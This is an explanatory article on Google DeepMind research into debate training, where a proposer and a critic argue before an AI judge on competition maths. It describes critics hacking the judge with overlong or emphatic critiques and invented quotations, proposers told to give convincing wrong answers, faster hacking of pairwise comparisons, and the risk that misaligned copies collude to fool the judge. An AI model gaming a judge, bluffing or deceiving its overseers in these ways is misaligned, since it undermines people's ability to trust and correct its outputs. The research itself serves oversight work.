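Tricks for fooling a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. The model trained with the judge alone showed a smaller gap in reward between the two sets. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a model that learns a trick on a few problems could use it on many others.

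### What the critic learned in 150 words

The critic often pointed out real gaps in a solution. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression. It found a lower limit for part of the expression and assumed that part could reach it. The critic objected that, at that limit, an equation that needed three positive solutions would have only one. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. The proposer's answer was about 15.86, while the true minimum is about 15.97.

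The critic also argued against correct solutions. It often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did later. In some runs, its instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct work, while in others they told it never to suggest that a solution was correct. It ended up behaving the same way under both sets of instructions because only votes against the proposer earned a reward. Its quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, won some votes but rarely a majority. When it accused a correct solution about logarithms of mishandling a special case, the judge checked that case and accepted the solution.

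This balance depended on word limits. In preliminary runs without them, the critic exploited the judge's preference for longer arguments by writing much longer critiques. It won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Even with the 150-word limit, the critic used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

A short critique can give a failing input or correct a sum, but it may not be enough to explain a subtle flaw. The length limit that prevents hacking could therefore also prevent useful criticism. This would matter more for a long research report than for a competition problem.

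#### Knowing that an answer is wrong and showing it

In a separate experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the true answers to train critics on solutions from a fixed model. A critic rewarded for classifying each solution correctly learned to tell right from wrong reasonably well, while one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The two rewards are not directly comparable, but the model could evidently learn to recognize errors that it had trouble convincing the judge about.

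The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge tended not to change its vote. The rules also made persuasion harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still end with the right answer. Even after accepting that a step was wrong, the judge might have to solve the whole problem itself. This removes much of the supposed advantage of debate, which is that exposing one error is enough.

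### Why Wells and colleagues saw more hacking

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems and recognize correct solutions, and Kenton and Janzer's team thinks this is why Wells's team shortened the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Google DeepMind's model still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticize solutions, and it could reason at length before writing.

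Nobody has tested this explanation, and the experiments also differed in their models, judges and training methods. The length of the critiques may matter more. A limit of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, and Google DeepMind's own critic came to dominate when it could write at length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect debate training to produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. The two results are therefore consistent with an unrestricted critic learning to hack the judge. Training runs on Google DeepMind's problems with several longer word limits would show how long critiques can get before the judge fails.

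### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

To test whether debate helps more when the judge can't solve the problems, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. They then compared training with the judge alone, with one critique, and with a critique followed by the proposer's rebuttal.

The judge's verdicts stayed most informative with the rebuttal and least informative without a critic, and answer accuracy followed the same order. A proposer trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal had made no difference.

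The weakened judge with a rebuttal gave less informative verdicts from the start than the normal judge with one critique, but its verdicts deteriorated at a similar rate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues infer that how quickly a judge's verdicts deteriorate may matter more than how good they are at first, although a poor judge also slows learning.

When facing the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer responded with accusations, often written in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal. In one example, the critic vaguely questioned a correct piece of calculus, the proposer explained why it was standard, and the judge accepted the solution. The rebuttal seems to have helped by countering bluffs, so it might be unnecessary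 with a critic that doesn't bluff.

### Models told to mislead

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also instructed the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. Early in training, it did this clumsily. One of its solutions included the sentence "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Another problem was to find the smallest whole number that is different from its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root, where the roots are rounded down and must also differ from each other. The proposer found that its method gave no solution, then answered 1024, whose seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2.

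With further training, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching a peak accuracy similar to that of a normally instructed proposer. It was rewarded for convincing the judge, which was apparently easier with a correct solution. The proposer also learned to ignore the instruction without a critic, so debate did not cause this change, but the critic kept the judge reliable afterwards.

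The researchers then also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same as with normal instructions.

They describe telling a model to deceive as a fairly mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might not stop as easily.

### Comparing two solutions made hacking faster

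Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried several alternatives, including one directly relevant to preference data. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the solution the judge preferred and 0 to the other. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge less likely to believe a wrong one. But the model learned to hack these comparisons faster than verdicts on each solution separately, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness.

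One likely reason is that the two solutions being compared are often both right or both wrong. If a model solves a problem in 70% of its attempts, two independent attempts are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In these 58% of pairs, the judge must choose based on something other than correctness, such as style or confidence, and one solution still gets the full reward. A judge that scored each solution separately could give two right answers the same high score and two wrong ones the same low score.

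Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a similar weakness without training a model against the judge. When they added irrelevant features that AI judges tend to like, about 35% of pairwise preferences reversed, but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores did.

Comparisons can still be better for choosing between existing outputs. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of pairs were tied. Its choices were better when it was asked to compare 7,000 pairs directly. A direct comparison reveals slight preferences that rounded scores hide. This is useful when those preferences reflect quality, but training can amplify them even when they don't.

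For DPO, it may be safer to have the judge assess each solution separately and keep only pairs in which it accepts one and rejects the other. Google DeepMind's experiment doesn't test this because it used reinforcement learning. It was also a preliminary run without held-out problems.

Another alternative, having the proposer write short numbered steps, lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline faster, perhaps because formatting took attention away from the mathematics. In preliminary runs, neither debates that allowed draws nor debates with a fixed critic did better than judge-only training.

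Kenton, Janzer and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's results had suggested that a fixed critic might do as well, but Arcadia's study didn't train any models.

### Deploying only the first answer

In a companion post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they can tolerate a dishonest critic. Developers would deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the critique and any rebuttal. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. The critic sees the solution before it responds, which forces the proposer to write solutions that can withstand any attack. Even so, they were disappointed by the critic's bold type, capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" errors, and they want to reduce this behaviour.

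However, the deployed model has also been trained as the critic, as in Wells and colleagues' experiment. Brown-Cohen and Kenton use debate mainly because rewarding a model for cheating on some tasks could make it more willing to cheat in general. Rewarding a critic for false accusations carries the same risk. Training separate models would reduce this risk but double the memory required.

The method also assumes that both sides try to win. If a model were already misaligned, its two copies could cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore propose starting with a model that doesn't yet cooperate this way and using competition to keep it from learning to.

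Google DeepMind's researchers developed the method for tasks whose answers software can't check, such as writing maintainable code or doing open-ended research. They expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results. So far, they have tested the method only on competition mathematics, where a judge can often settle a dispute by calculating. A persuasive but wrong argument about a research plan may be much harder to recognize. To study such tasks, they suggest training smaller models with a small judge and using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of true answers.
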